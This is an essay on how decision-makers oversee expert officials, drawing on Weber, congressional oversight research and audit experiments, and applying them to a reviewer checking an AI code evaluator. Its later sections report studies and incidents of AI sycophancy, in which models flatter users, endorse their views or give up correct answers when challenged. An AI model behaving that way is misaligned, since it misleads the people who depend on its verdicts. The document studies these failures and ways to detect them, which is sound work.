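A minister's own staff, however loyal, can examine only the papers that reach them. In the German text reprinted in *Weber*, an article in Harper's, Weber wrote that every bureaucracy tries to increase its advantage in knowledge by keeping its knowledge and intentions secret. He accepted that there are good practical reasons for some secrecy, but thought that officials' interest in power led them to keep far more secret than those reasons justified. In his view, the "official secret" was the bureaucracy's own invention, and officials defended nothing else so fanatically.

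A parliament that can obtain expert knowledge by its own means threatens that secrecy. Weber's example was the right of inquiry, the power to set up a committee that summons witnesses and demands documents. He expected officials to fight it, because they prefer a badly informed and therefore powerless parliament as long as its ignorance suits their interests. An agency that wants a bigger budget, for example, will gladly tell parliament about the work it cannot afford to do.

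### The right of inquiry in Germany

*Federal Constitutional Court Defines the Power of Parliamentary Minorities* (Röben, 2002) reports that Weber wanted members of parliament to be professionals with full access to the information that gave the executive its power. Weber also argued that a minority of members should be able to start an inquiry. The majority in a parliamentary system usually keeps the government in office, so it has little wish to embarrass ministers.

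Weber published his pamphlet on parliament and officialdom, *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland*, in 1918. Article 34 of the Weimar Constitution, adopted the next year, let one fifth of parliament's members demand an investigative committee and require it to hear particular evidence. Article 44 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, raised the threshold to one quarter because its drafters thought radical parties had abused the right under Weimar. Röben found no equivalent of this minority right in other European parliamentary systems.

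The right to start an inquiry is of little use if the people under investigation can choose the evidence. After Chancellor Helmut Kohl lost office in 1998, the new majority of Social Democrats and Greens set up a committee to find out whether political donations had influenced government decisions. The Christian Democrats, now in opposition, wanted the committee to examine the Social Democrats' property and publishing interests too, and to question the new chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. The majority refused, saying these matters were outside the committee's mandate.

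In April 2002 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a committee must normally take the evidence that a qualified minority requests. The majority may refuse only if it gives comprehensible reasons, for example that the request is illegal or meant only to cause delay. The court accepted the refusal to question Schröder because the opposition had not justified its request well enough, but it held that the majority could not simply dismiss the requests about its own party's finances. In an earlier case, the court had protected a minority's inquiry from a majority that tried to slow it down by adding topics.

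The court has also held that a government may withhold evidence about matters still in progress, but not about past ones. An inquiry is therefore more useful for finding out what officials did than for deciding what to do next. A software team that wanted a quicker way to inspect work could let any member insist on a closer check of a change before release, even if everyone else wanted to go ahead.

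### Why an expert may not help her look

An official can also withhold hints about where to look. Aghion and Tirole considered a subordinate who has information that would make his superior's investigation easier. An informed superior picks her own favourite project instead of approving his, so he helps her only if he expects to gain more from her choice than from his own.

Suppose the official finds his favourite project nine times in ten. He will help the minister check his work only if the project she would choose brings him, on average, more than nine tenths of what his favourite would. If he found his favourite only three times in ten, he would help her as long as her choice brought him more than three tenths on average. The officials who know most therefore have the most to lose by making their work easy to check. They can make it hard without lying, for example by sending the minister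 four boxes of documents without an index.

An AI evaluator has no such motive, but the company that sells it might if its customers would switch to a rival after comparing the two products' errors.

### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), the best-known account of how legislators inspect agencies, distinguishes police patrols from fire alarms. In a police patrol, the overseer looks for problems whether or not anyone has complained, by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting offices or holding hearings. In a fire-alarm system, she waits for affected people to complain and then investigates. She sets up this system by giving citizens and interest groups access to information, a right to challenge officials in court, and help in organising.

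Patrols take up legislators' time and require paid staff, while the people who complain bear most of the burden of an alarm. According to Magazinnik's (2020) summary of the argument in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators prefer alarms because they can concentrate on matters their constituents care about and take credit for fixing them. On this view, a Congress that seldom patrols has not necessarily neglected its duty.

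An alarm has no effect until somebody responds to it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know much more about the procedures that let people complain than about when individual legislators choose to intervene. A member of Congress who receives forty complaints about an agency may pursue only the two that interest her.

An overseer on patrol misses whatever she does not examine, and she will spend much of her time on work that is in order. An alarm misses harm that people do not notice, cannot trace to the agency or find too small to complain about. If a payments program overcharged ten million customers by a penny each, the company would gain £100,000, but hardly any customers would complain. A trade association might notice a penny on every transaction because it could add up its members' losses, but customers with no organisation have nobody to do this for them.

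Some mistakes even benefit the people best placed to report them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes the economist Canice Prendergast's point that an agency's clients will complain when it wrongly refuses a benefit, but not when it wrongly grants one. Similarly, students complain about marks that are too low, but not about marks that are too high.

An error can grow very large without setting off an alarm. Ban and Hill put the American government's improper payments at $247 billion in the 2022 financial year. These include tax refunds paid without the required checks and payments to healthcare providers whose licences had been suspended or revoked. The recipients had little reason to object. Agencies detect such payments by patrol, drawing a sample from the previous year's accounts and checking each item in it. The government eventually recovers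 about half the money.

The reviewer's team hears from similar complainants. Programmers protest when the AI evaluator rejects good code, but have no reason to protest when it approves bad code. If the team makes the evaluator more lenient after each complaint, the complaints will stop and more faulty changes will get through. Customers will report being charged twice, but few will report not being charged at all.

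An evaluator that warns too often is not much better than one that never warns. Cameron and Gordon discuss research on American appeal courts, where a judge who disagrees with two colleagues can alert the Supreme Court by writing a dissent. A judge with extreme views may dissent over small departures that the Supreme Court would rather ignore, and it may stop paying attention to him. A reviewer who receives forty warnings about every change will probably stop paying attention to her evaluator too.

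### What a layman can learn from an alarm

Someone who cannot judge an expert's proposal may also be unable to judge a complaint about it. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) ask when a legislator can overcome the secrecy Weber remarked on. They object that writers who equate delegation with abdication merely assume that legislators cannot learn what experts know, and that these writers' opponents merely assume the opposite. A companion paper, *Learning from Oversight* (1994), also derives the conditions under which each side is right.

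In their model, an agency has proposed a new policy, and a legislator must either accept it or keep the old one. She does not know exactly what the new policy would do. An informed outsider tells her that it would be better or worse for her than the old policy, but may be lying. The truth may come out before she decides, and an outsider caught lying is penalized. She can also pay to investigate the policy herself.

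Suppose a minister wants a budget of 5 for a programme that now costs 7. Her officials propose a new design, but she cannot tell what it would cost. An association of local councils, which would like to spend 10, assures her that the new cost would be closer to 5 than the present cost is. There is an even chance that the truth will come out in time. If it does, and the association has lied, the damage to its reputation will hurt it as much as losing one point of budget.

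If the design would cost 7.5, a lie would gain the association half a point when it worked and lose it a whole point when it failed, so the association would tell the truth. A lie is worthwhile only if the design would cost more than 8. The minister therefore still does not know that the assurance is true, but she knows that the cost is not between 7 and 8. If she can rule out a cost above 8 by other means, such as a legal limit on the programme, she can believe the association.

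Lupia and McCubbins identify four conditions that help her learn from an outsider:

- He faces a penalty for lying.
- Somebody who knows the facts has taken an action that was costly to take.
- He and she probably want the same outcome.
- Somebody may check what he told her.

Except in extreme cases, no single one of the four is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, she learns nothing from him and has to investigate for herself or decide in ignorance.

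A penalty for lying works only if the liar might be caught, could then be punished, and would mind the punishment. The second condition, that the expert has visibly put in effort, is less obvious. An agency that has spent two years preparing a new policy must expect it to differ a good deal from the old one, or it would not have gone to the trouble. The minister can infer from this that the change deserves her attention, but not whether it would be good for her.

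That inference fails for an AI evaluator. A twenty-page critique from a colleague suggests that he found something worth an afternoon, but an evaluator can write twenty pages about a trivial fault as easily as about a serious one. The reviewer can learn more from the effort of a customer who spent an hour on the phone reporting a double charge. The evaluator also has no reputation to protect, so the penalty has little effect, and the reviewer usually knows too little about its leanings to be sure they match her own. Of the four conditions, the possibility of checking is the one she can most easily create.

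Lupia and McCubbins suggest that a legislator can help create the conditions for learning by encouraging opponents to check each other's claims. They conclude that Congress has many ways to create these conditions, so it can delegate without abdicating. Their account of what Congress could do is convincing, but they treat the legislature as one person and don't address which legislator would make the effort.

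### Leaving inspection to somebody else

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, considers two committees that want the same thing from an agency. Either committee can pay for an audit of what the agency's work really needs to cost. The committees watch each other's investigations, so both learn what either one finds.

Suppose the truth is worth 10 to each of two committees, and an audit that is certain to reveal it costs 12. One audit would be worth 20 to them together, but neither will pay 12 for a benefit of 10, and each would like the other to do it. The agency escapes inspection because there are two committees, even though they have no disagreement it could exploit.

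Better audits can make this worse. Suppose an audit costs 2.2 and succeeds 60% of the time. If one committee has already ordered an audit, a second raises the chance of learning the truth from 60% to 84%. That increase is worth 2.4 to the other committee, so both order audits. If the success rate rises to 70%, a second audit raises the chance only from 70% to 91%. That increase is worth 2.1, less than the audit costs, so only one committee orders an audit. The chance of learning the truth falls from 84% to 70%, and the committees' combined gain after paying for audits falls from 12.4 to 11.8.

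A committee may audit anyway if it can keep some of the benefit for itself. Gailmard gives the example of the publicity a committee gets for attacking government waste. But a committee that wants publicity will probably investigate a scandal before a dull subject that matters more.

Two people who must both approve a software change face the same temptation, particularly if each knows the other is good at the job. A team can reduce it by naming one person to read each important file and recording who did. If the double charge gets through, everyone will know who was supposed to read that part of the code.

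### Whether inspection changes what agencies do

*Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein 2018) begins with a hearing that seems to have sped up a slow agency. In 2000, after defective Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress told the road safety agency to set up a system by mid-2002 for collecting accident claims from manufacturers. The agency was slow to do so. A House subcommittee criticised the agency's head at a hearing in 2002, and the first phase of the system was complete nine months later.

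One case cannot show what the agency would have done without the hearing. Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from reports by their internal inspectors, the Government Accountability Office's lists of major problems, and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the subject of each criticism within a year, and whether the criticism recurred the year after it was first made. Criticisms that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. He estimates that hearings prevented about 47 recurrences a year, while 239 criticisms recurred anyway.

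A criticism can disappear from such a list even if the agency hasn't solved the problem, because editorial writers may lose interest once Congress has taken it up. Committees also choose their subjects, and Feinstein found that they were more likely to hold hearings when Congress as a whole might credibly pass a law against the agency, since a committee can embarrass officials but cannot punish them by itself. These may be the cases in which an agency would have given way most readily even without a hearing.

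Ban and Hill had a better measure of whether the problem got smaller, which was agencies' rates of improper payment. They found that hearings lowered these rates by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The rate appeared to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because officials looked harder and found more errors, so a committee that judged its hearing by the next set of figures would think the hearing had done harm. Letters from legislators, new laws and presidential orders had no consistent effect on the rate.

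The two results are compatible. An agency can finish an overdue database once Congress demands it, but an official who wants to reduce improper payments after a hearing still has to find them among millions of proper ones. Hearings are also only one part of congressional oversight. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) concludes that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had counted. Some agencies that had no hearing in the studies by Feinstein and by Ban and Hill may therefore have been under other pressure from Congress, which would make hearings look less effective than they are.

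Feinstein recommends giving several committees authority over each agency, so that one committee unwilling to oversee an agency cannot protect it. Gailmard's argument is a reason for caution, because a willing committee may do less once it can rely on another. Sharing oversight makes most sense when the current overseer is unwilling to do it.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Benjamin Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment on audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate their actual cost and compared the estimates with the villages' accounts. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of missing spending by about eight percentage points.

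In other villages, Olken tried something closer to a fire alarm. He had hundreds of residents invited to meetings where the organisers had to account for the money, and in some places he also gave out anonymous comment forms. On average, this did little to reduce the amount that went missing. Each villager bore only a small share of the loss and could leave it to a neighbour to complain. The result supports using patrols for this kind of harm, but auditing every project costs much more than auditing a few, and a road is easier to measure than the quality of most official advice.

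### Rechecking a sample of AI verdicts

The reviewer inspects an AI evaluator mainly to find out how often it is wrong. The Indonesian villages were more careful because they knew an audit was coming, but the prospect of a recheck will not make an AI evaluator more careful.

She need not recheck everything. If a share p of the verdicts is wrong and she rechecks n of them at random, the probability that she finds at least one error is

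1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the verdicts are wrong and she rechecks 150, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those is wrong. But she may reread a faulty change and miss the fault, as the evaluator did. If she recognises only half of the errors she looks at, the effective error rate is 1%, and her chance of finding any falls to 78%. She would have to recheck about 300 verdicts to bring it back to 95%.

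| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 150 if she recognises all errors | If she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 53% | 31% |
| 1% | 78% | 53% |
| 2% | 95% | 78% |
| 5% | over 99% | 98% |

Finding no errors in a sample of the AI's verdicts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decision-maker may not recognise every error. If she would recognise every error and finds none in 150 verdicts, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the AI's verdicts are wrong. If she would recognise only half of the errors, that figure rises to 4%.

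She can estimate what share of errors she recognises by having a colleague put twenty faults into old changes and mix the faulty changes with sound ones. If she finds ten, she recognises about half. The true share may be lower, since a fault a colleague thought of is probably easier to find than one nobody thought of.

She has time to understand only about five changes a week, so rechecking 150 would take her thirty weeks. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, in which case her sample would come from a model she no longer uses. She could share the work with colleagues, or concentrate on the changes where errors are most likely or would do the most harm.

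Suppose the evaluator gives 6,000 verdicts in those thirty weeks and gets 120 wrong, all on the 600 changes that affect payments. One payments verdict in five is then wrong. If she recognises every error she rechecks, she can get the same 95% chance of finding one by rechecking only fourteen payments changes, in about three weeks. She should still recheck a few of the other changes at random, because she may be mistaken about where the errors are.

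These checks must score the evaluator's original verdicts, before anyone corrects them. Suppose the evaluator gives 1,000 verdicts and gets 60 wrong, and a colleague notices and corrects 40 of the mistakes. The final record contains 20 errors, but that 2% error rate measures the evaluator and the colleague together. If her manager mistakes it for the evaluator's own error rate and decides she is no longer needed, the rate will rise to 6%.

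The team's system should therefore save the evaluator's first verdict in a form that nobody can edit, along with the exact version of the code it judged. The reviewer should choose her sample only after the evaluator has given its verdicts, so nobody can prepare the sampled changes with special care. She should also record her own judgement before she sees the evaluator's.

### Inspecting the developer

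By rechecking verdicts, the reviewer learns how the evaluator has performed on her team's work, but not how its developer trained it, what went wrong in the developer's internal tests or whether the next version will behave differently. To find out, she would need access to the developer's records and to the model itself, which an ordinary customer is unlikely to get. Developers also report limits to what anyone can learn about a model by reading its stated reasoning.

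In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies have third-party evaluators embedded in them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged that his company would match the commitment. In early October both pledges were less than a month old, and they are evidence of the companies' intentions, not of what evaluators have been able to inspect.

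An embedded evaluator looks for problems inside the company, so he could find one before it harms any customer. How much he can do depends on which records he can open without asking, whether he can publish a finding the company dislikes, and who can remove him. If the company can end his contract whenever it likes, he has a reason to soften his criticism. Like a French official on loan to a minister's cabinet, he may also come to see things as the people he works with do.

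On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Legislation such as Illinois's Senate Bill 315 can make outside audits compulsory.

Requiring an audit is not enough if the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.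 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The repeated measurements gave the auditors what Lupia and McCubbins call verification. A second team could provide the same safeguard in an audit of an AI company by repeating some of the tests on the same version of the model. But the safety of an AI system is harder to measure than pollution, so the two teams might disagree even if neither was lenient.

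The European Commission can investigate AI developers without their consent. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act (2024) rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind on which most AI evaluators run. It can demand documents from a developer. If it cannot tell from these whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union.

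The act combines patrols with alarms. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a dangerous model, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain that its developer has broken the rules. A company that sells an AI evaluator could complain about the developer that supplies its model, but it would have to weigh complaining against its dependence on that developer for the next version. The reviewer's team, which only uses the evaluator, may know too little about the model to persuade anyone.

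If the Commission or an embedded evaluator publishes its findings, every other government and customer can read them, so each has a reason to leave the next inspection to somebody else, as Gailmard's committees do. A customer who relies on such a report should at least ask which version of the model the inspectors examined and whether they tested it on work like hers. If they tested whether last spring's model would help with weapons, the reviewer would learn almost nothing about whether this month's version can spot a double charge.

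## Choosing, rewarding and removing the experts

A decision-maker needs a way to replace an expert who serves her badly. Weber thought that this power made modern monarchs much stronger against their officials than feudal lords had been. In the text reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, he explains that other people are always waiting for promotion, so the monarch can easily replace an official who is inconvenient or too independent. Only an official with property of his own can risk losing his salary, so a ruler gains power by recruiting from families without property.

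Weber's exception was the "canal rebels". In 1899 conservatives in the Prussian parliament, some of them also Wilhelm II's officials, voted down a canal he wanted. The government removed about twenty of these officials from their posts, but parliament approved only part of the canal, and not until 1905. Weber believed that officials could completely defeat a monarch who thought he needed the support of their class.

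A queue of candidates for their jobs makes officials more obedient, but it does not help the ruler see who knows the subject. Weber observed that voters, as laymen, can judge a candidate's expertise only from experience, after he has served. A minister choosing between two economists cannot judge their expertise much better.

### Appointing allies

The minister may find it easier to judge what a candidate wants than what he knows. If she appoints someone who shares her aims, she can believe more of what he tells her and safely leave more decisions to him. Political scientists call this the ally principle. Terry Moe argued in 1985 that presidents have good reason to prefer "responsive competence", meaning skill used to advance their own programme, over the neutral competence that civil service reformers wanted.

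An ally may know less, however, because the minister is choosing from a smaller group. In the earlier example, the career officials were worth 0.54B to a minister who approved whatever they proposed. A perfectly loyal ally who finds the answer only half the time is worth slightly less, at 0.5B. An ally may also overlook the same things the minister does, since he starts from the same assumptions. Anyone who wants the job also has a reason to claim that he shares her aims.

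### Why officials become yes-men

An official may benefit from hiding disagreement with the minister. *A Theory of “Yes Men”* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that this incentive can exist even if nobody enjoys flattery. When a firm cannot measure a worker's results directly, his supervisor has to judge his work against her own opinion, so he benefits from finding out what that opinion is. *Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model as a problem of estimating a number.

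Suppose an official studies a project and estimates that it will cost £60 million. The minister has a rougher estimate of £100 million, and nobody will know the true cost until long after she has settled his bonus. If she paid him the same whatever he reported, he would have little reason to study the project carefully. So she pays him more the closer his figure comes to hers. This works as long as he does not know her figure. Both figures are estimates of the same cost, so his best guess at hers is whatever his study shows, and a more careful study will bring him closer on average.

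Then he hears a rumour that she expects about £100 million. If he thinks the rumour is as good a guide to her estimate as his study is, he will report £80 million. Suppose she considers his work three times as reliable as her own. If he had reported his study's figure of £60 million, she would have settled on £70 million. If she treats his £80 million as the study's figure, she will settle on £85 million, because she has counted her own opinion twice. She cannot subtract the distortion, because she does not know what he heard or how much he believed it.

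Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, found that firms respond similarly when supervisors favour some workers over others. These firms tie pay less closely to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, although they know the rules will sometimes produce the wrong result. Pay scales based on grade and length of service may therefore help to keep a civil service's advice honest, even though they look wasteful.

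Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *“Yes Men,” Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so firms do not have to choose between them. This weakens Prendergast's conclusion for firms that can write such a contract, but few ministers can write their officials' contracts.

Another objection, from Hanson, is that real bosses with yes-men usually announce their opinions, while a sensible boss in the model hides hers until the reports are in. He suggests that real bosses do this because they have bosses too, who will think badly of a manager whose staff disagree with her. The minister could write down her estimate and show it to nobody until the official has reported, but she will find this harder if she has already announced the policy publicly.

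### Why experts want secure jobs

Officials who expect to lose their jobs may never become experts. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Gailmard and Patty ask why anyone would spend years mastering an agency's records, procedures and policies when other employers would pay little for that knowledge. In their model, some officials, called zealots, care about policy, while others, called slackers, care only about pay. Slackers learn nothing and leave because they can earn more elsewhere in the second of the model's two periods. The legislature cannot pay officials extra for expertise, so it can offer only discretion, meaning a range of policies from which the official may choose, and only zealots value that.

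Suppose a zealot would value the better policy that his expertise made possible at 8 in his first period. If he stays for a second, the legislature trusts him with more discretion. He would value policy under his own control at 10 more than policy made by an ignorant newcomer. Staying costs him 1 in lost pay. If he left, there is also one chance in four that his successor would be a zealot who did the work for him, and that chance is worth 2. Staying is therefore worth 10 − 1 − 2, or 7. If p is his chance of keeping the job when he wants it, learning is worth

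8 + 7p

Suppose an official will learn only if he gains more than 12 from it. With a 90% chance of keeping his job, he gains 14.3, so he learns. With a 50% chance he gains only 11.5, so he does not learn and leaves after the first period. The legislature then has no reason to give officials any discretion, because they know no more than it does.

Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all", because the officials who take the trouble to learn are the ones with policy aims of their own. The exception is an official who wants exactly what the legislature wants. Giving such an ally a secure job may work until an election, but he stays in his job afterwards, and the next government may not share his aims.

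In the model, an official's chance of keeping his job does not depend on how well he does it, and the legislature cannot punish him for bad results. The model therefore shows the benefits of job security but leaves out the harm done by secure officials who are idle or incompetent. Gailmard and Patty acknowledge that security takes away one way of motivating people. Weber had noticed that a strong right to one's office also makes it harder to fill posts with the ablest people and holds back the ambitious.

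Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) add that politicians cannot bind themselves not to meddle in officials' work, but well-chosen pay and promotion standards can partly make up for this. The right standards depend on whether private employers also want what the officials have learned. An agency that trains tax lawyers, for example, has more reason to worry about losing them than one that trains experts on its own benefit rules.

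### Programmes run by appointees

Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office under George W. Bush graded almost every federal programme from 0 to 100. Its examiners and the agencies answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) used these grades to compare programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs with those under career civil servants. The appointees' programmes scored lower. Lewis's 2008 book, *The Politics of Presidential Appointments*, put the gap at about five or six points after allowing for differences between programmes.

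Appointees had more education and had more often managed businesses or charities, but neither education nor that experience was related to their programmes' grades. Career managers had worked longer in the bureau and stayed longer in the job, and both were related to higher grades. This fits Gailmard and Patty's claim that the valuable knowledge is what people acquire inside an agency.

Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, later used the full set of 1,016 programmes, whose average grade was 66.9. Programmes under people from the president's campaign or party scored lowest, those under other appointees came next, and those under career managers scored highest. The numbers behind this ranking are very uneven:

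| Manager | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Senate-confirmed appointee | 776 |
| Other political appointee | 110 |
| Career civil servant | 86 |

Only 16 managers, with 84 programmes between them, had publicly listed jobs with the campaign or the national party. For many programmes, the easiest official to identify was a cabinet secretary, who probably had little to do with running them. Gallo and Lewis therefore repeated the analysis without those cases.

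Nobody assigned managers to programmes at random, and presidents may send appointees to the programmes that are hardest to run or that they most want to change. In his *Web Appendix for “Testing Pendleton's Premise”*, Lewis also considers the possibility that some appointees want their programmes to fail. Some managers were better at answering the questions. On the other hand, the examiners worked for the president who had chosen the appointees, so they had little reason to mark them down.

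The gap is modest compared with the grades' standard deviation of 18 points. A president might also accept programmes graded five points lower if they do more of what he was elected to do, which the grades do not measure. But appointments can also affect career staff, who, Gallo and Lewis point out, have less reason to stay and learn when outsiders get the best jobs. Many experienced people left the Federal Emergency Management Agency in the first two years of the Bush administration, after the president had put his campaign manager in charge.

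The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* argues from a nineteenth-century case that political influence does not simply drive out expertise. American politicians filled the Post Office with thousands of loyalists, but took it for granted that an expert should run the Steamboat Inspection Service. One small agency cannot show what usually happens, but it suggests that politicians protect expertise when its absence would be obvious, and an exploding boiler is easier to notice than a poor forecast.

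A mix of appointed and career officials may work better than either kind alone. Lewis reports research finding that American states' economic forecasts were most accurate when an appointed director led career staff, or when a career director led staff he could dismiss at will.

### The rule on policy-influencing officials

The United States has been deciding how far to reduce job security for career officials. In October 2020 President Trump created a category, Schedule F, for career officials who influence policy, and removed their protection against dismissal. President Biden abolished it in January 2021. Trump restored it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it is now called Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, published the final rule on 5 February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March.

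The office expected the rule to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce. Political appointees hold about 4,000 posts. A post moves into the new category only when the president places it there by a further executive order. Officials in these posts lose the right to the usual notice and chance to improve before dismissal, and the right to appeal to the independent board that hears other employees' cases. The government must still recruit for these posts on merit, and the rule forbids loyalty tests and dismissals for party reasons. Unions and other groups sued to stop the rule.

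Supporters argue that voters choose a president to direct policy, and that he cannot do so if officials who disagree with him can delay his orders without risk. They also cite a survey in which only about a quarter of federal supervisors were confident that they could remove someone for poor performance. Gailmard and Patty's model partly supports them, since it predicts that expert officials will have aims of their own.

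Opponents reply that an official who can lose his job at any time will stop telling his superiors what they do not want to hear. They also doubt that the ban on political dismissals will work, because the agencies that dismiss people are largely responsible for enforcing it. The model supports the opponents too, because the rule makes the officials whose discretion makes expertise worth acquiring less likely to keep their jobs. A future president of either party could also use the rule against the people this one keeps.

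The harm the rule does will depend on how often presidents use it. Most officials will still expect a long career if presidents dismiss a few hundred people who would not do their jobs, but new officials will plan for four years if each new president replaces thousands. The research on states' forecasts is another reason for caution. The rule puts at-will staff under appointed directors, which was not one of the two combinations that produced the best forecasts, although forecasting is only one kind of government work.

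### How AI systems learn to agree

An AI evaluator has no career to protect, but its developer rewards it during training. People, or other AI systems, compare several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed people's ratings and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it.

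In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made its GPT-4o model more sycophantic. After an update, the model praised bad ideas so freely that the company began to withdraw the update after three days. OpenAI explained that it had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some of its own testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in small-scale trials seemed to like it, so the company released the update.

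This closely resembles Prendergast's model. A rater who cannot tell whether an answer is right judges it by whether it seems right to her, just as the minister compared the official's figure with her own. But Prendergast's worker conforms because he expects a reward, and would stop if the reward stopped. The reviewer's AI evaluator will keep agreeing with her even though she doesn't reward it, because other people rewarded agreement months earlier. Changing how she pays for the evaluator will not fix this. The official also had to rely on rumours to learn what the minister thought, whereas users often tell an AI system what they think in the same message as the question.

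Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often AI models defer to their users. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading models questions about mathematics and medicine, then told them their answers were wrong. The models gave way in 58% of cases. In about 44% of all cases they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15% from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of these changes did no harm, but a model that gives way whenever someone objects is a poor check on that person.

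Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev tested something closer to an evaluator's work in *BrokenMath* (2025). They altered competition theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement in 29% of cases. One might have expected mathematics to be the safest subject, since GPT-5's developer could check mathematical answers during training far more easily than policy advice.

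Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that eleven AI models, when advising on personal conflicts, endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. After receiving agreeable advice, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated that advice as better and trusted it more. Developers who train on such ratings will therefore tend to make the problem worse unless they correct for it.

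These models are no longer the newest, and none of the three experiments involved reviewing code, so a reviewer should measure her own evaluator. She can submit the same fifty changes twice, once with a note saying she thinks they are ready and once with a note saying she is worried about them. If the evaluator recommends approving forty the first time and thirty the second, about ten of its verdicts depended on her opinion, unless the number of approvals varies that much between identical runs.

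Hanson's advice to the boss works well here because the reviewer can easily keep her opinion out of her instructions. She should also leave out other people's opinions. Programmers usually attach a description to each change, and if it begins "safe, minor tidying", the evaluator can tell what the programmer hopes to hear. The evaluator could first judge the code alone, then compare it with the description.

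### Who appoints the evaluator

The reviewer uses the evaluator every day but usually has no power to appoint it.

| Power over the expert | For a career official | For a rented AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what his or its training rewards | Universities and the civil service | The supplier |
| Choosing who or what does the job | The department, sometimes the minister | The reviewer's employer, from what suppliers offer |
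| Correcting habits | His superiors | The supplier by retraining, the employer by changing instructions |
| Removal | The department, within the rules on dismissal | The employer by cancelling, or the supplier by withdrawing the model |

Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that power struggles persist in organisations that use AI agents, and that the advantage moves to whoever controls an agent's objective and permissions. He argues by analogy with Weber and has not tested the claim, but it fits the table. A reviewer who is unhappy with her evaluator can complain to her employer, which can complain to the supplier.

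Suppliers sometimes change their decisions if enough customers complain. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. The protests only delayed the model's removal, and OpenAI finally withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many of the protesters were defending a model that others had criticised for flattering its users.

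Finding out whether a new supplier's evaluator is better takes much more work than switching to it, which may only require altering a few settings. Suppose a team tests both evaluators on forty old changes with known faults. If the present evaluator finds thirty of the faults and the new one finds thirty-two, the difference could easily be due to chance. The team would probably need several hundred faulty changes to confirm an improvement that small. It would also have to rewrite its instructions and learn the new evaluator's weaknesses. It should therefore switch only for a large improvement or a much lower price, as its present supplier knows.

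Gailmard and Patty's problem of whether an expert will invest in learning the work becomes, with an AI evaluator, a problem of whether the team will invest in learning about the evaluator. If the supplier may replace the model in six months, the reviewer has less reason to spend weeks studying its mistakes. She can protect some of that work by keeping it in a form she can use with any evaluator, such as a collection of old changes with known faults and a plain list of the harms she wants to prevent. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, a team that runs it can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, although it must then maintain the model itself.

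Her employer could also keep a rival evaluator ready, as Weber's monarch kept a candidate waiting. If the rival judges one change in ten, the team will already have working instructions for it and some record of its verdicts when a replacement is needed. The threat of replacement may influence the company that sells the current evaluator, though not the evaluator itself. A government that buys for a hundred departments can make that threat more effectively than a team of twelve.

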